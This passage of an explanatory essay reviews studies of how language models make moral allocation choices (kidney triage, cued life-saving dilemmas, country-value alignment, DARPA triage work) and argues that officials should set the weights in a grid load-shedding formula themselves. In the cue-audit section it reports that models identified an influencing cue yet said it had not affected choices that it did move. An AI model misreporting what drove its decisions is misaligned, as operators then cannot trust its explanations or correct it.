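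Ignoring disagreement within a country may be a bigger fault than ignoring differences between countries, since people disagree far more within countries than between them. In 52 per cent of Ng and Kasneci's tests, the model gave the same answer all 100 times. A population that splits 75 to 25 on a question would get the majority's answer every time.

### Who gets the kidney

Two studies of kidney allocation, which is closer to triage than a car crash is, compare models with people who answered the same questions. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2025) gave several models 14 choices between patients who differed in age, drinking and number of dependents. The models mostly agreed with people in preferring younger patients and lighter drinkers, but differed from them on dependents. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, favoured the patient with fewer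 dependents.

The models also ranked the eight patients from Freedman and colleagues' kidney survey. People gave age more weight than drinking, but many models gave drinking more weight. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, regardless of that patient's drinking or health. In choices that divide people, the models gave more weight than people did to the years a transplant would add, and less to how long a patient had waited.

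Human respondents often hesitate over such choices. When Dickerson and colleagues added the option of flipping a coin, people used it in most scenarios, but the models rarely did. Rewording it as "I need more information" made little difference. An engineer who waited for the controller's model to signal a close call might therefore never get a signal.

In a second study, models deciding which of two patients should get a kidney left the choice to chance most of the time. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) compared people's and models' decisions when one patient had no history of harming their health and the other drank heavily, smoked or used drugs. It covered 12 models, seven of them tested both with and without written reasoning. On a five-point scale, people rated the second patient's responsibility for the behaviour at 4.42 on average, and the models rated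 it at 4.43. But 67.6 per cent of people gave the kidney to the first patient, compared with 9.4 per cent of the models' answers with written reasoning and 24.7 per cent without it. Most of the models' remaining answers left the choice to chance.

This gap between judgement and choice may not be a contradiction. The models also rated allocating by past behaviour as more unfair than people did, at 5.6 against 3.9 on a seven-point scale. Someone can hold a smoker responsible for smoking and still think a hospital should ignore it, as many medical ethicists do. Hosseini and colleagues think training on human ratings may encourage this answer but doubt that it is the full explanation.

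In the later study, the models still chose chance when the option read "flip a coin", so wording did not explain the difference from the earlier study. The two patients in the later study differed only in their behaviour, which the models would not use, whereas the earlier patients differed in ways that the models did use. A model may therefore treat two sites as tied only when the remaining difference is one it was trained to disregard. The human comparison groups in both studies were mostly Western, so the gaps between models and people might be different elsewhere.

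Asking a model for its principles could easily mislead an operator. The answer might be that all lives have equal worth and that frail people are at greater risk from cold, but the model might still cut power to the care homes. The operator would find this out only by testing how the model allocates power.

### One sentence in the prompt

A model's allocation can change when someone adds a remark to the prompt. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) asked models from five families to save one of two groups, each with between one and ten people. They ran every choice without a cue, then with a cue favouring one group, and then with the same cue favouring the other. One cue was "I personally would prefer to save" followed by the group's name. Others cited a survey or gave examples of earlier choices.

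On average, a cue moved the choices by 15 percentage points, while repeating a test without a cue moved them by about one. But in 17.7 per cent of the statistically significant effects, the choices moved in the opposite direction to the cue. In one example, a DeepSeek model had to choose between saving five young people and six old people. Without a cue, it favoured the old people. It saved the young people in five of eight trials when the cue favoured them, and in six of eight when the cue favoured the old people.

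Eight trials are too few to prove much about that one choice, but the wider pattern is based on many thousands of answers. Such reversals were about twice as common when the cue opposed a model's existing preference as when it supported it. An engineer who noticed that a model neglected the old and added "give priority to the elderly" would therefore face a higher risk of such a reversal. The models also differed greatly. GPT-5.2 without written reasoning accounted for many of the reversals, while the DeepSeek models produced few.

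The DeepSeek example also shows that results carry over poorly between tests. Choosing six old people over five young ones implies valuing a young person less than 1.2 times as much as an old one, which would lead a controller to heat the care homes. Yet two earlier DeepSeek models put youth above everything else in the kidney comparisons, where each choice was between two patients. A utility that relied on the kidney results would expect the school to get the heat.

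The researchers then asked the models whether anything in the prompt was meant to influence them. In 78 per cent of the trials with significant reversals, the models correctly identified the cue but answered that it had not affected their choice. Models that reasoned in writing responded less to personal appeals but much more to examples of earlier decisions. If an operator pasted last winter's switching log into the prompt for background, the model might treat it as a precedent.

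### Fitting a model to a country or a person

The simplest way to adapt a model is to tell it which country it is in. In Ng and Kasneci's audit, this had no effect on average, with rank agreement at about 0.05 whether or not the prompt named the country. Also asking the model to reason step by step lowered agreement to −0.079. Adding short descriptions of what people in the country tend to favour, and of exceptions, raised it to 0.319. But Ng and Kasneci based those descriptions on the same Moral Machine results that they used for scoring, so the prompt contained part of the answer. Even with the descriptions, the model got worse at tracking national preferences in choices between larger and smaller groups.

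Dao-Sy and colleagues tried to align a model with a country's values without giving it any of that country's Moral Machine results. They used the World Values Survey, which covers people's beliefs in about 66 countries and territories, to write four personas for each country: a young, a middle-aged and an older person, and one representing the whole country. The model answers each dilemma once as each persona, and the program averages the four score gaps. The program then searches twice for a small adjustment that no persona strongly opposes, and reduces the adjustment if the two results differ.

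The reason for attending to disagreement is statistical. Suppose the model's default is a distance Δ from the country's true position, and the four personas scatter around that position with variance τ². The share of the suggested correction that gives the smallest expected error is:

Δ² / (Δ² + τ²/4)

If Δ is 1 and τ² is 1, the program should apply 80 per cent of the correction. If τ² rises to 4, it should apply only 50 per cent. Nobody knows Δ in practice, so the program uses the agreement between its two searches as a rough substitute.

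Finally, the program blends each result with a running average of its earlier results for the same country. Dao-Sy and colleagues tested the whole method on seven models and 20 countries, with 310 dilemmas per country from MultiTP. It reduced the gap between the models' preferences and those of people in each country by 10 to 24 per cent on six models and by 3 per cent on the smallest. But a written summary of the country's values barely changed the one model they tried it on.

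The paper's own checks make the gains less impressive. The persona average and the running average accounted for most of the improvement, and removing the adjustment step slightly improved the results. Using the wrong country's profile made little difference. On one model, the method reduced the distance by about 0.09, and substituting a random or very different country's profile shrank that reduction by no more than 0.003. On a larger model, the reduction shrank by about 0.02. Much of the improvement may therefore come from making the model's answers less extreme, which lowers the measured distance, rather than from representing a particular country.

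The running average would be a poor fit for a controller. By the last of the 310 dilemmas, it made up 93 per cent of the score, and it mixed results on age with results on sex, fitness and pets. A method can come close to a country's average this way while giving little weight to the individual case. Dao-Sy and colleagues warn against using their method for decisions about individuals in healthcare and, like Dignum, distinguish what a majority prefers from what ought to govern.

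DARPA, the American military's research agency, has worked on fitting software to chosen people instead of whole countries. Its In the Moment programme, announced in 2022, concerns battlefield and mass-casualty triage, where experienced medics can disagree and no answer is clearly right. For an early test under the programme, published in 2024 as *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, Hu, Ray and colleagues wrote 62 triage scenarios and labelled the possible choices by six attributes of a decision-maker, including fairness and concern for what people deserve. They then used prompts to steer open models towards or away from each attribute, and found that combining several weighted answers made the models' choices match the intended attribute more closely.

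The scenarios were written exercises, and the models were small by current standards. The approach does require an official to choose the values openly, by naming the medic or the attributes the software should follow, but the official still needs a reason to prefer one competent medic to another.

### A controller without a rule set

If a utility let a language model divide the 6 MW without giving it rules, the model would apply values that came from the writers of its training text, the people who rated its answers and its developer. None of them had decided how much age should count in allocating the grid's power. Buying a different model could change the priorities without any official deciding to do so. For example, in Ng and Kasneci's American scenarios about social status, DeepSeek R1 helped the higher-status person in 3 per cent of choices, while Gemini did so in 90 per cent.

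An operator could estimate the hidden weight by keeping the care homes at 1.2 expected deaths and varying the school's figure until the model switched from one site to the other. A switch at 0.6 would imply an age weight of 2, and a switch at 0.3 a weight of 4. The operator would have to repeat the test with the sites in a different order, with different wording and after every update. If the results ranged from 2 to 4, they would straddle the break-even weight of 3, and which building stayed heated could depend on the phrasing of the prompt.

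Officials can avoid this by setting the weight themselves in the load-shedding formula. A language model could still read messages from the sites and report that the school hall is full, which an engineer can check by telephone. It should not estimate harm from those messages without a check, because a default preference for the young could lead it to overstate the risk to the children. If the model alone made the choice and a resident's daughter later asked why the care homes had lost their heating, the operator could give her only an explanation generated by the model, which might leave out what changed the choice.
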